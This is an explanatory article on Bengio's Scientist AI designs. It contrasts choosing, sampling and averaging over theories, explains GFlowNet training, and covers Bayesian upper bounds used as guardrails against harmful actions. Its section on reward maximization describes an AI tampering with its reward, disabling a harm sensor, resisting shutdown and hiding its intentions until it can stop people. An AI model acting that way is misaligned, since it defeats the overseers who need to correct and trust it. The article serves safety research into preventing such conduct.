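# Posterior sampling instead of reward maximization in Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI designs

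## Choosing the best theory, sampling theories and averaging over them

Scientist AI is a proposed type of AI that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, has developed the proposal with collaborators since 2023. The work is now based at LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025.

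The finished system would answer questions with probabilities. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the system receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and outputs 0.05. Researchers could use such a system to generate and test hypotheses. It could also serve as a guardrail by estimating the risk that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that risk is too high. Bengio and his collaborators contrast it with AI agents, which companies train to act toward goals and which may develop unintended ones, such as self-preservation.

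Several theories usually fit the same data, and they can disagree about the cases that matter. This is an old problem in statistics, and any system of this kind faces it. The system could commit to the best theory, draw one at random with better theories more likely to be chosen, or combine the predictions of them all. Bengio has argued from the start against committing to a single theory. His designs use both random draws and averages, which are easy to confuse but give very different answers.

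### From blog posts to the 2026 design

In a May 2023 blog post, *AI Scientists*, Bengio described two neural networks. The first, which he named the AI Scientist, would generate theories one at a time, each with roughly its probability given the data. He considered it the safest kind of AI because it would have no goal and make no plans. The second would learn only from the AI Scientist and would answer questions by averaging over theories. He named it the AI Agent because people could act on its answers, for example by asking how to achieve a goal and then following the answer.

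In February 2024, Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* addressed how to block dangerous actions. Ordinary training methods tend to settle on one explanation of the data even when others fit equally well, because nothing in the training objective prevents this. A system that relies on one explanation can then be confidently wrong about a catastrophe. Bengio proposed rejecting an action if any plausible theory predicts that it will cause major harm. If the true theory is among the plausible ones and predicts such harm, the rule rejects the action.

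Later that year, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio and six co-authors turned the idea into mathematical upper bounds on the probability of harm. Their method searches for a theory that is both cautious and plausible. They tested it only on toy problems small enough for exact calculation.

In February 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) followed with a full research plan that joined two components. A world model generates theories of cause and effect, and an inference machine takes a question with a candidate answer and returns the probability of that answer. The world model's theories are also used to produce synthetic data for training the inference machine.

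*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) rearranges the design around the Predictor, a network with no memory between queries that returns the probability that a statement is true. The Explainer generates further statements, which nobody has observed directly, for the Predictor to evaluate as steps toward an answer. The Scaffold, an outer layer of code, controls what is released. It uses the Guardrail, a check that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted chance of harm too far.

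The 2026 design also puts conditions on the data and the training. Contextualization rewrites the training data to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". Consequence invariance means that training never favors a Predictor because of the effects its released answers would have.

LawZero has published accounts of the design, a formal safety argument and an experiment on existing language models, but no working Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), it plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' models. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to the work (LawZero, 2026).

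### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian inference, the mathematics behind all these proposals, starts by giving each theory a prior, which is its probability before any data come in. In his February 2024 post, Bengio suggests making the prior proportional to 2^−L, where L is the number of bits needed to write the theory in some fixed language. Each extra bit halves the prior, which makes this a precise form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations.

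The likelihood is the probability that a theory gives to the data that in fact came in. Multiplying prior by likelihood, and rescaling so that the results for all theories add up to one, yields the posterior, the probability of each theory given the data:

P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / Σ P(H′) × P(D | H′)

H is a theory, D is the data, and the sum runs over every theory H′ under consideration. The numerator may be easy to compute for any one theory, but the denominator is impractical to compute because a language rich enough for science can express far too many theories to sum over.

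A posterior over theories does not yet answer a question such as whether it will rain. For that, one takes each theory's prediction, weights it by the theory's posterior probability and adds up the results. This average is the posterior predictive:

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(H | D) × P(y | x, H)

Here x is the question and y a possible answer.

### Four theories and one action

Suppose that exactly one of four theories, A, B, C and D, is true, and that a guardrail has to predict whether a proposed action will cause harm. The numbers in this example are invented.

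| Theory | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Chance of harm from the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.40 | 1% |
| B | 6 | 0.30 | 1% |
| C | 4 | 0.20 | 50% |
| D | 2 | 0.10 | 90% |

Only the ratios between the scores matter. They add up to 20, so A has a posterior probability of 8/20, or 0.40. A scores twice as high as C, which could happen if both fit the data equally well and C took one more bit to write down. That small difference separates a theory on which the action is nearly safe from one on which it is as likely to be harmful as safe.

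Choosing the best theory means taking the one with the highest posterior probability and answering as though it were true. This method selects A and estimates a 1% chance of harm. That estimate doesn't account for the 30% probability that C or D is true.

Posterior sampling draws one theory at random, with each theory's chance of being drawn equal to its posterior probability. The draw gives an answer of 1% seven times in ten, when it selects A or B, 50% twice in ten, and 90% once in ten. The answer to the same question can therefore change from one draw to the next, though it is usually the same 1% that choosing the best theory gives.

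Averaging over all four theories gives

0.40 × 1% + 0.30 × 1% + 0.20 × 50% + 0.10 × 90% = 19.7%.

No single theory predicts 19.7%, so drawing one theory from the posterior could not produce that figure. Theories C and D contribute 19 of the 19.7 percentage points, although together they have less than a third of the posterior probability.

The cautious rule in Bengio's 2024 posts goes further and uses the worst plausible theory. If "plausible" means a posterior probability of at least 10%, that theory is D, and the answer is 90%. With a cutoff of 15%, D drops out and the answer falls to 50%. At 25%, only A and B remain and it falls to 1%. The formal version in the February post is less abrupt because it multiplies a theory's probability by the harm that the theory predicts. C then scores 0.10 and D 0.09, and any threshold below 0.10 would block the action. With millions of theories instead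 of four, a low threshold might block nearly everything, and Bengio lists excessive caution among the open problems.

If the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of harm, choosing the best theory always lets the action through, and drawing a single theory at random lets it through seven times in ten. Averaging over the theories always blocks it, as does using the worst plausible theory at the 10% cutoff. Random sampling by itself adds rather little safety here, while keeping C and D in the calculation reliably blocks the action.

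If two explanations fit the data equally well and one of them predicts harm, the 2025 design by Bengio and colleagues should average over both to estimate the overall probability of harm, rather than pick one arbitrarily. The Guardrail in the 2026 design likewise uses the Predictor's estimate of the posterior probability of harm, rather than the prediction of one randomly drawn theory.

### Sampling as a route to the average

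The designs sample theories largely because nobody can list them all. The standard technique, Monte Carlo averaging, is to draw N theories from the posterior and average their predictions. In the four-theory example, the standard error of that average, its typical distance from the true average, is about 30/√N percentage points. With ten draws, there is still a 3% chance that every draw is A or B, which would give an estimate of 1%. Randomness is unwanted in this use, and more computing reduces the typical error, to about three points with a hundred draws and about 0.3 with ten thousand.

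A network can also learn to give the average directly. This approach, called amortized inference, does most of the computing once, during training, so each later answer is quick. In the 2026 design, the Predictor can either answer in one step or average over a small set of statements that the Explainer has sampled. Bengio and colleagues intend both answers to approximate the same posterior probability. The 2025 design also has one correct probability for every query, and a perfectly trained inference machine would return that number each time, with no random variation from sampling.

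Real networks will fall short of this, and the average depends on the quality of the theories that go into it. In 2024, Bengio worried most about missing modes, plausible theories to which the network wrongly gives almost no probability. If the sampler never produces D, the remaining scores add up to 18 and the average drops from 19.7% to 11.9%. If it never produces C either, the average drops to 1%, the overconfident answer that averaging was supposed to prevent. Drawing more samples from the same network would not reveal the gap, because the network hardly ever produces the missing theories. Bengio proposed drawing some hypotheses from a different, more exploratory model during training, and making sure that the candidates include the theories humans have already written down.

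Sometimes, though, people need the sampled theory itself. In 2023, Bengio imagined that the AI Scientist would express its theories in digestible pieces, comparable to scientific papers, for people to read. A medical researcher looking for a new hypothesis has little use for a bare probability such as 19.7%. In that setting, sampling determines which theories people see, so it matters how strongly the sampler favors the highest-scoring ones.

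### Reward and mild optimization

Machine learning researchers often call such a score a reward. For a sampler of theories, the reward is a non-negative number attached to each theory, equal to its prior times its likelihood. In the example the rewards are 8, 6, 4 and 2. They depend on the data and the length of the theory, not on what happens after the system answers. The word can mislead because in reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI agents by trial and error, reward is a payoff for what the agent does, and training pushes the agent to collect as much as possible.

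A reward maximizer would produce A every time. A generative flow network, a type of neural network that learns to build objects with probability proportional to their reward, would produce A in 40% of its draws and D in 10%. Bengio and colleagues liken ordinary training to reward maximization, which can settle on any one high-scoring solution, and they liken the Bayesian approach to reward matching, which tries to find all the high-scoring solutions.

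Mild optimization means deliberately limiting how hard a system pursues an objective, so that it does not seek out extreme solutions. The motivation is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once someone optimizes hard for it. In AI, according to the 2025 paper, a small ambiguity in human instructions can grow into serious harm when a capable system searches for the plan that satisfies them best. A mild optimizer stops short of the best-scoring plan. For instance, a quantilizer picks at random from the top-ranked fraction of a trusted set of options.

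Posterior sampling resembles this in that it favors high scores without always taking the highest. The resemblance may be shallow, since theories are scored on brevity and fit to the data, and plans on their results. Someone who worries about extreme plans need not worry in the same way about extremely good theories.

It is unclear how much the designs rely on sampling. The 2025 paper presents its Bayesian treatment of rival theories as a safety advantage. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) instead attributes safety to separating claims from facts in the data and to a training process that never rewards real-world consequences. In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Bengio summed up the approach as building honesty into AI to make it safe. An honest forecaster could compute its probabilities by sampling or by some other method.

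Is drawing theories in proportion to their posterior probability a form of mild optimization? And does the argument that Scientist AI would be safe depend on its being one?

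## How a generative flow network learns to sample in proportion to reward

A sampler of theories can score any one theory but cannot add up the scores of them all, so it has to work without the denominator in Bayes' rule. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Emmanuel Bengio, Moksh Jain and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, 2021) introduced the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, for this kind of problem. The network builds each object one piece at a time, and training adjusts how it selects each piece.

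Unlike a language model, which learns from text that people have written, a GFlowNet doesn't need examples of good theories, only a way to score the theories it produces. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2025 proposal that only computing power limits how closely such a network can approach the posterior, though the posterior itself still depends on the data.

### Flow through a tree of choices

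A GFlowNet starts from an empty object and adds pieces until it selects a stop action. In a molecule, a piece might be a small group of atoms, and in a diagram of causes and effects, it is an arrow from one variable to another. Each stage of construction is a state, and only finished objects receive a reward.

The name comes from a comparison with water running through pipes. Water enters at the empty object and leaves at the finished ones, and the amount that leaves at each finished object equals its reward. Nothing leaks on the way, so the flow into every state equals the flow out of it:

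Σ F(s″ → s) = R(s) + Σ F(s → s′)

F(s → s′) is the flow along the step from state s to state s′. The sum on the left covers every state s″ that leads directly to s, and the sum on the right covers every state that s leads directly to. R(s) is the reward, which is zero for unfinished objects. The condition applies to every state except the start.

Flow is an unnormalized probability, so only the ratios between flows matter. At each state, the network samples its next step with probability equal to the flow along that step divided by the total flow through the state.

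Suppose the network samples from the four theories in the earlier example, which have rewards of 8, 6, 4 and 2. It first decides whether the theory includes a mechanism by which the action could do serious harm. Only C and D include one. It then chooses between the two remaining theories. The total flow is 20, of which 14 goes towards A and B and 6 towards C and D.

| Theory | First choice | Second choice | Probability |
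|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14/20 | 8/14 | 0.40 |
| B | 14/20 | 6/14 | 0.30 |
| C | 6/20 | 4/6 | 0.20 |
| D | 6/20 | 2/6 | 0.10 |

Multiplying along each row cancels the 14 or the 6 and leaves the theory's reward divided by 20, which is its posterior probability. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues proved that this works in a network of any size, because the probability of reaching a state equals the flow through it divided by the total flow. This is true at the start, which every run visits. If it is true of all the states that lead to a state s, then adding up the chances of arriving at s from each of them gives the flow into s divided by the total flow. The result therefore extends step by step to the finished objects.

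Whether the system samples also depends on how it uses the flows. If it always followed the largest flow, it would produce A every time.

### Several routes to the same theory

In this tree, only one route leads to each theory. Most real objects can be reached by many routes, because the order of assembly doesn't matter. For instance, a causal diagram with ten arrows can be built by adding the arrows in any of 10! = 3,628,800 orders, all of which produce the same diagram.

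A method that treats every route as a separate object will oversample objects with many routes. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues showed that such a method produces an object x with probability proportional to n(x) × R(x), where n(x) is the number of routes to x. If D had two routes and the other theories had one each, D would appear in 4/22 of the draws, or 18%, instead of 10%. Long theories generally have far more routes than short ones, so the error would work against the prior's bias toward simplicity. The flow condition avoids this error by adding up the flow from all routes into an object before comparing the total with the reward.

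### The trajectory balance loss

Training corrects an untrained network's flows by reducing a loss, which measures how wrong they are. The 2021 loss compares the inflow and outflow of each state. It uses logarithms because flows near the start can be exponentially larger than flows near the end. A later loss, detailed balance, checks one step at a time. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) explains that with either loss, a mismatch at a finished object affects the choices at the start only after many updates. The problem is worse for long routes, and the route to a detailed scientific theory would be very long.

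Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, proposed a loss that checks a complete route at once:

L(τ) = [ log ( Z × Π P_F(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) / ( R(x) × Π P_B(sₜ₋₁ | sₜ) ) ) ]²

- τ is a route s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ from the empty object s₀ to the finished object x = sₙ, and Π means the product over all its steps.
- P_F(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) is the probability that the network, at state sₜ₋₁, moves on to sₜ.
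- P_B(sₜ₋₁ | sₜ) is a backward probability: given state sₜ, the chance that the state before it was sₜ₋₁. The network can learn these values, or the researchers can fix them, for example by treating all possible previous states as equally likely.
- Z is a trainable number, the current estimate of the total flow.
- R(x) is the reward of the finished object.

When the loss is zero, the fraction inside the logarithm equals one, so Z × Π P_F = R(x) × Π P_B. Suppose this is true of every route, and add up both sides over all the routes that end at x. The left side becomes Z times the total probability of producing x. The right side becomes R(x), because the backward probabilities of all the routes into x add up to one. Therefore

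P(x) = R(x) / Z

The probabilities of all finished objects add up to one, so Z must equal the sum of all the rewards. If the objects are theories and the reward is prior times likelihood, P(x) is the posterior and Z is the denominator that was impractical to compute.

In the four-theory tree, every backward probability is 1. An untrained network that makes both choices evenly gives each theory a 25% chance. With Z set to 20, the fraction on the route to A is 20 × 0.25 / 8 = 0.625, and the loss is about 0.22. On the route to D, the fraction is 20 × 0.25 / 2 = 2.5, and the loss is about 0.84. The network produces A too rarely and D too often. All four losses reach zero only when Z is 20 and the probabilities are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

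A network that always produced A could also get a loss of zero on A's route by setting Z to 8. Its losses on the other routes would be very large, since it gives them almost no probability, but they affect training only if training includes those routes. The guarantee of proportional sampling applies only to a network whose loss is zero on every route.

The training routes don't have to be sampled from the network's current probabilities. In their molecule experiment, Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues mixed in uniformly random choices with a weight of 5%.

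### The first experiments

Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial four-dimensional grid with eight positions along each side, or 4,096 cells, small enough to compute the exact probabilities for comparison. The network started in one corner and at each step either moved one position along one dimension or stopped. Stopping near one of 16 peaks earned a reward of about 2.5, while the reward between peaks was as low as 0.001. The GFlowNet came close to the correct probabilities even when the peaks were most isolated.

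They compared it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the traditional way to sample from such a distribution, which moves through the space by small random changes. MCMC needed exponentially more samples to reach a given accuracy. A standard reinforcement learning method also found all the peaks, but more slowly, and only after the researchers made it act much more randomly than usual.

The second experiment was a search for drug-like molecules, with up to 10^16 possible states. The reward was another model's prediction of how strongly a molecule would bind to a particular protein, on a scale where most scores fell between 0 and 10. That model was trained on 300,000 molecules, only 233 of which scored above 8. The best GFlowNet run generated up to a million molecules during training and found 2,339 different ones that scored above 8, only 39 of which were in the original dataset.

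The GFlowNet's best molecules were also more varied. Those scoring above 8 had more than 1,500 different core structures, compared with fewer than 100 for an MCMC method designed for molecules. Among the top 1,000 molecules, the average similarity between pairs was 0.44 for the GFlowNet, 0.59 for MCMC and 0.62 for reinforcement learning. These figures show that the network found many kinds of good molecule, but not how accurate its probabilities were, which the researchers could measure exactly only on the grid.

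*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) came much closer to what Scientist AI would need than generating molecules with a binding score as the reward. Its network generated causal graphs, which are theories about which variables depend directly on which others, drawn as arrows. The network started each graph with no arrows and added one at a time, and a filter ruled out any arrow that would complete a loop. The reward was the graph's prior times the likelihood of the data, so a perfectly trained network would sample from the posterior over graphs.

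With five variables there are 29,281 possible graphs, few enough to score every one. Deleu and colleagues did this for 20 artificial problems with 100 data points each, and found that each possible arrow's frequency in the GFlowNet's samples closely matched its exact probability. With 20 variables, an exact comparison was no longer feasible, but the GFlowNet recovered the true graphs about as well as the best existing methods. With 50 variables it remained competitive, though its results varied more, partly because the network no longer closely met the conditions it was trained to satisfy. Larger datasets also made training harder, since a single arrow could change a graph's score drastically.

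On real data, the GFlowNet's approximation was noticeably worse than the exact posterior. Deleu and colleagues used 5,400 measurements of proteins in human immune cells, some taken after researchers had interfered with particular proteins. They compared the inferred arrows with a reference graph from earlier research, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact posterior scored 0.816, the GFlowNet 0.700 and MCMC 0.665. The reference graph may be incomplete, but the exact posterior and the GFlowNet were scored against the same graph, so much of the gap between them probably comes from the approximation.

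Bengio and colleagues cite this sampler as an early implementation in their 2026 design, but the design doesn't require a GFlowNet. Any training objective works if the posterior is its only minimum.

### How far the method has scaled

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had tried such samplers only on theories from narrow domains, which were short enough for a much smaller network than those in leading AI systems to handle. Since then the networks have become far larger, mainly through work on language models. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) used the trajectory balance loss to fine-tune language models on mathematics and other tasks. Some computers generated answers while another trained the model on them, which made training at least four times faster.

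Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, applied a related method to a language model with 235 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Its objects are worked answers to mathematical problems. The target probability of an answer y is proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(β × r(y))

where π_ref(y) is the probability that the original model gives to the answer, r(y) is a score for correctness, and β sets how much the score counts. This has the same form as a posterior, with the original model as the prior and the exponential factor as the likelihood.

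The main obstacle was estimating Z. An earlier method, FlowRL, trained a small extra network to estimate Z for each question. When Liu and colleagues replaced the network's estimates with random noise on a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy only moved from 35.6% to 36.2%, so the network had contributed almost nothing. It also made training unstable. On an artificial target with three separate peaks, FlowRL spread its samples almost evenly and missed the peaks. GFlowRL instead estimates Z from a group of answers to the same question.

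That change allowed the largest model to train stably, although limited hardware restricted the run to 30 steps. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 81.3% to 83.4%, while a reward-maximizing method reached 82.4% after 100 steps. A language model also rated the variety of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The answers scored 3.93 with GFlowRL training and 1.21 with the reward-maximizing method.

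The large run therefore shows that this kind of training can work in a very large network and improve its answers, but it is much weaker evidence that the network samples with the right probabilities. Liu and colleagues' proof of proportional sampling leaves out an adjustment for answer length that they use in practice, and that adjustment distorts the target. They expect the distortion to be small because answers to the same question usually have similar lengths. Nobody can check this the way Deleu and colleagues checked their five-variable graphs, because there are too many possible answers to list.

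*Particle GFlowNets* (2026) calls GFlowNets "notoriously difficult to train" and considers this the main obstacle to their wider use. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026), which builds on a mathematical link between GFlowNets and entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, also identifies estimating Z as a significant problem at large scale.

For theories about the world, even the reward is hard to compute. A formula gives the likelihood of a small causal graph, and a program can check the answer to a mathematical problem. But a broad scientific theory leaves many details unspecified, and its likelihood is an average over all the ways to fill them in. In the 2025 design, the inference machine would estimate that average. Bengio and colleagues expect it to underestimate the likelihood of theories whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out. If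 such an underestimate cut D's reward from 2 to 1, a perfectly trained sampler would put the chance of harm at 16.0% instead of 19.7%.

### Missed groups and misjudged shapes

In their 2025 design, Bengio and colleagues describe two ways a sampler with limited training can go wrong. They compare the space of theories to a landscape in which height represents probability, and training to exploring it with just an altimeter, which measures height only where the explorer has been. The explorer might never find some of the mountains, or might find a mountain but get its shape wrong.

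A missed mountain corresponds to the missing modes that worried Bengio in 2024, and it can be a whole group of good theories. In the four-theory tree, the network loses both C and D if it almost never takes one branch, the one with a flow of 6. The estimated chance of harm then drops to 1%, below the guardrail's 5% limit.

A network that never tries C or D can settle on Z = 14, with probabilities of 8/14 for A and 6/14 for B, and still have zero loss on every route it visits, so the training loss may not show the error. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) gives a milder example, in which a GFlowNet drew too many samples from a region it had already learned well and misrepresented other likely regions.

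Common measures of accuracy can also hide the failure. In another of the protein experiments by Deleu and colleagues, the graphs produced by a rival method, BCD Nets, were on average closer to the reference graph than those of any other method, but its 1,000 samples contained only two different graphs. It scored well partly because it drew very few arrows and so included fewer false ones.

Missing a group can also make an action look more dangerous than it is. A network that lost A and B instead would estimate a 63% chance of harm, which is too high, and the guardrail would block the action. Overestimating harm makes the system less useful, but it is less dangerous than underestimating it.

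In the second failure, the network finds the group but samples its theories in the wrong proportions. Suppose it correctly sends 30% of its draws to C and D. The estimated chance of harm would be 15.7% if all those draws went to C and 27.7% if they all went to D. Both estimates are wrong, but the guardrail would still block the action.

Errors of shape are usually less serious because similar theories tend to make similar predictions. An exception would be a close variant of A that held 5% of the total probability and predicted a 90% chance of harm. Confusing it with A would lower the estimate by about 4.5 percentage points, nearly the guardrail's entire limit.

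Bengio and colleagues propose different remedies for the two failures. To avoid missing groups, they keep Bengio's 2024 proposal to include theories humans have written down, though the system could still miss a better theory that nobody has thought of. To handle errors of shape, they would estimate how far off the network's probabilities might be and tighten the guardrail accordingly. If the limit were 5% and the possible error three percentage points, the guardrail would block any action with an estimated risk above 2%. More computing should reduce the error and allow a looser threshold. This second remedy wouldn't catch a missed group if the error estimate relied only on theories the network had already found.

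In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues deal with the problem partly by assuming that, as training continues, the Predictor's answers approach the posterior on all but a vanishing share of the questions it receives. They acknowledge that after any finite amount of training it may still be overconfident on rare questions, and they suggest extra caution where safety is at stake. These rare questions may well include ones about unprecedented disasters.

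## The view that sampling from the posterior is itself a source of safety

More computing power should make a reward maximizer more dangerous, because it gets better at finding flaws in the goal it was given, but should make a posterior sampler safer, because its probabilities move closer to the correct ones. Bengio based his case for Bayesian methods on this contrast in a December 2023 talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*. On this view, much of the safety comes from the training target, which requires a network to represent every plausible theory instead of settling on one.

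### The case against maximizing reward

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. In their 2025 design, Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this search can produce an agent with the wrong goal.

The first is goal misspecification, in which the reward fails to capture what people want. An AI rewarded for reducing the prevalence of deadly diseases could get a perfect score by eliminating all life. Bengio and colleagues compare such loopholes to legal tax avoidance. They doubt anyone can close them all in advance, because a foolproof specification might have to list exponentially many unacceptable behaviors.

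The second is goal misgeneralization, in which the reward is right but the agent learns to pursue something else that coincided with it during training. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that usually lay at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

Bengio and colleagues worry most about reward tampering. An AI's reward is a number in a computer's memory, and an agent that gained access to that memory could set the number to its maximum, much as a grown grizzly can take the fish a trainer used to reward it with as a cub. They cite a 2022 result by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne that such tampering is the optimal policy under mild assumptions. The agent would also have reason to stop people from switching it off, and to hide its intentions until it could stop them.

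They expect these problems to grow with capability because a stronger optimizer pushes a measure further past the point where it stops being a good guide (Goodhart's law). In his talk, Bengio illustrated this with two curves, the true reward and an estimate of it, which look alike at a random sample of points. An optimizer looks for the points where the estimate is highest, and at some of those the estimate is badly wrong.

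People dispute how well this describes real systems. An audience member asked how likely reinforcement learning was to produce an agent that maximizes reward. Bengio thought it did not at the time, but was unsure about systems a few years away. The tampering argument in particular is about an ideal maximizer, and a trained agent may fall well short of one.

Bengio and colleagues propose addressing Goodhart's law by keeping the AI uncertain about how the world works and what people intend, and having it act conservatively given that uncertainty. The system must therefore retain alternative hypotheses, which they believe ordinary training tends to discard.

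### Two explanations that fit equally well

Ordinary training can produce a learner that puts all its belief in one of two equally good theories, because doing so scores as well as dividing its belief between them. If only the discarded theory predicted harm, the learner will not take that harm into account.

More data won't necessarily show which theory is correct. Records in which two quantities rise and fall together fit both the theory that the first causes the second and the theory that the second causes the first. The theories differ only in what they predict would happen if someone changed one of the quantities. In his February 2024 post, Bengio points out that several causal models can remain compatible with even an infinite amount of such data. Experiments would help, but some are impossible, such as moving the sun. A guardrail needs to predict what such interventions would do, because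 it has to judge the effects of actions that nobody has yet taken.

A network trained to match the posterior must give equal probability to two theories with the same prior and likelihood, so it fails at its task if it drops one. A reward maximizer can drop one of two equally good policies without penalty. If each policy earns a reward of 10, the maximizer averages 10 with either one or any mixture of the two. In their analogy with reward matching, Bengio and colleagues include an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading choices out, which makes the even mixture the best answer.

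The analogy concerns how learners spread probability, and it applies to theories as well as policies. The 2025 design mainly spreads probability over theories, including theories of what an instruction means. If a safety rule has several plausible readings and an action would be dangerous on only one of them, the system should still account for that danger, whereas a reward maximizer that had settled on a convenient reading would have no reason to.

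In his talk, Bengio gave the example of a robot that faces two doors and has two equally likely theories about them. On the first theory, people die if the robot goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. On the second, it gets cake if it goes left, and nothing happens if it goes right. A robot that arbitrarily settles on one theory has a 50% chance of believing the second and going left. The first theory is then true half the time, so the overall probability that people die is 25%. A robot that keeps both theories in mind goes right, where nobody dies under either theory.

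The same reasoning applies to an AI that plans by simulating the world. A world model trained by ordinary maximum likelihood, which selects the theory that makes the data most probable, will be overconfident in places. A planner that searches the model for the best outcome can then find what Bengio and colleagues call "false treasures", which exist in the model but not in reality.

Averaging across models can keep a planner from acting on one model's error. Suppose the best plan is actually worth 10, but one model wrongly values another plan at 50. A planner using only that model picks the wrong plan. If nine other equally plausible models value that plan at 0, its average value is 5, and a planner using the average picks the best plan. This works only when the models make different mistakes, because averaging does not remove an error that all ten share.

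### Upper bounds on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, tried to turn this caution into a guarantee. They consider several theories that fit the data equally well, one of which is correct, though it is not known which. Averaging the theories' estimates of harm can give the wrong answer if the correct theory is in the minority. A guarantee requires using the highest estimate, which must be at least as high as the correct one. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the bounds also take account of each theory's posterior probability.

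The first bound is for data points that arrive independently from a fixed source. Write H* for the true theory, and let Ĥ be the theory with the largest value of

P(H | D) × P(harm | H)

so that Ĥ is both fairly plausible and fairly alarming. Bengio and colleagues proved that, after enough data,

P(harm | H*) ≤ P(harm | Ĥ)

The proof relies on the fact that the true theory, H*, eventually becomes the most probable one. From then on, Ĥ cannot be more probable than H*. But the product of Ĥ's probability and the harm it predicts is at least as large as the same product for H*, so Ĥ must predict at least as much harm.

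The bound can fail until there is enough data, and the result does not specify how much is enough. In the four-theory example, this method picks C, which puts the chance of harm at 50%, but if D is true, the chance is 90%.

Independent data are unrealistic for an AI whose surroundings change, partly because of what it does. The second bound drops that assumption. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The bound is then the highest chance of harm that any theory in this set predicts. It holds at every moment, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, provided that

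α < δ × P(H*)

Here P(H*) is the prior probability of the true theory. The condition works because, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. If the true theory had a prior of 1% and the designers accepted a 5% chance that the bound fails, α would have to be below 0.0005.

Nobody knows the prior of the true theory, because nobody knows which theory is true. Under the prior that Bengio suggested, which halves with every extra bit in a theory's length, a true theory only 100 bits long would have a prior of about 10^−30. An α smaller than that would admit an enormous number of strange theories, and some of them would probably predict disaster from almost anything. The guarantee is sound, but it may be too cautious to use unless the true theory is very simple.

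Both bounds also assume that the true theory is on the list, that the list is countable, and that the system can compute the posterior. If the true theory is missing, the posterior can still settle on the closest available theories, but the probabilities of harm they predict need not bound the real probability.

One application is to reward tampering. One theory is that the system's records of harm show whether harm occurred, and another is that they show only whether a sensor registered it. As long as the sensor works, both theories fit the data equally well, however much data there is. A system that had settled on the second theory would not count disabling the sensor as harm. With a small enough α, the set very probably contains both theories until the first time the sensor fails. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

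### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever had ten visible on-or-off features, and a hidden pattern determined which features added to the payout. There were 1,024 possible patterns, few enough to compute the posterior exactly. Each pull paid a random amount around the lever's average, and the agent favored levers that it expected to pay well. If a single payout went above a limit, the machine exploded and the episode ended. The limit was roughly the average payout expected from the best lever, so the levers with the highest average payouts were also the most likely to cause an explosion.

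Each episode lasted at most 25 pulls, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. Before every pull, a guardrail ruled out levers whose estimated chance of explosion was above a threshold. One guardrail used the posterior average, two used the bounds, and a fourth, unlike the others, had access to the true pattern.

With a low threshold, the agent never died under the guardrail based on the average. With higher thresholds it died many times, and it generally earned less than under the cheating guardrail. The second bound rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the bound rejected few actions and the agent died often. At intermediate values, it performed much like the average, sometimes with lower earnings and more deaths and sometimes with higher earnings and fewer deaths. The first bound was about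 as conservative as the second with a low α, even though the experiment violated its assumption of independent data.

The results near α = 1 come closest to testing the overconfidence argument. At exactly 1, the set contains only the most probable theory, so the guardrail relies entirely on the best explanation, which Bengio warns against. The frequent deaths support his warning. The plain average did well by comparison when the threshold was strict, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from keeping the other theories in the calculation. But no method of handling uncertainty makes up for a threshold that is too loose. Even the guardrail with access to the true theory had many deaths at a threshold of 10%, because a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls gives a 93% chance of dying.

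### Covering the theories and drawing one at random

None of the four guardrails drew a single theory at random and acted on it. The two-door example shows why that would have been a poor choice. A robot that draws one theory from the posterior draws the second theory half the time and goes left, so its overall probability of killing people is 25%. Bengio calculated the same risk for a robot that settles on one theory arbitrarily. The robot is safe only if it considers both theories before it chooses a door.

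Suppose each of ten plausible models contains its own false treasure, a plan that the model wrongly rates as the best. A planner that draws one model and searches it for the best plan will find a false treasure every time. Only a planner that checks each plan against several models is protected.

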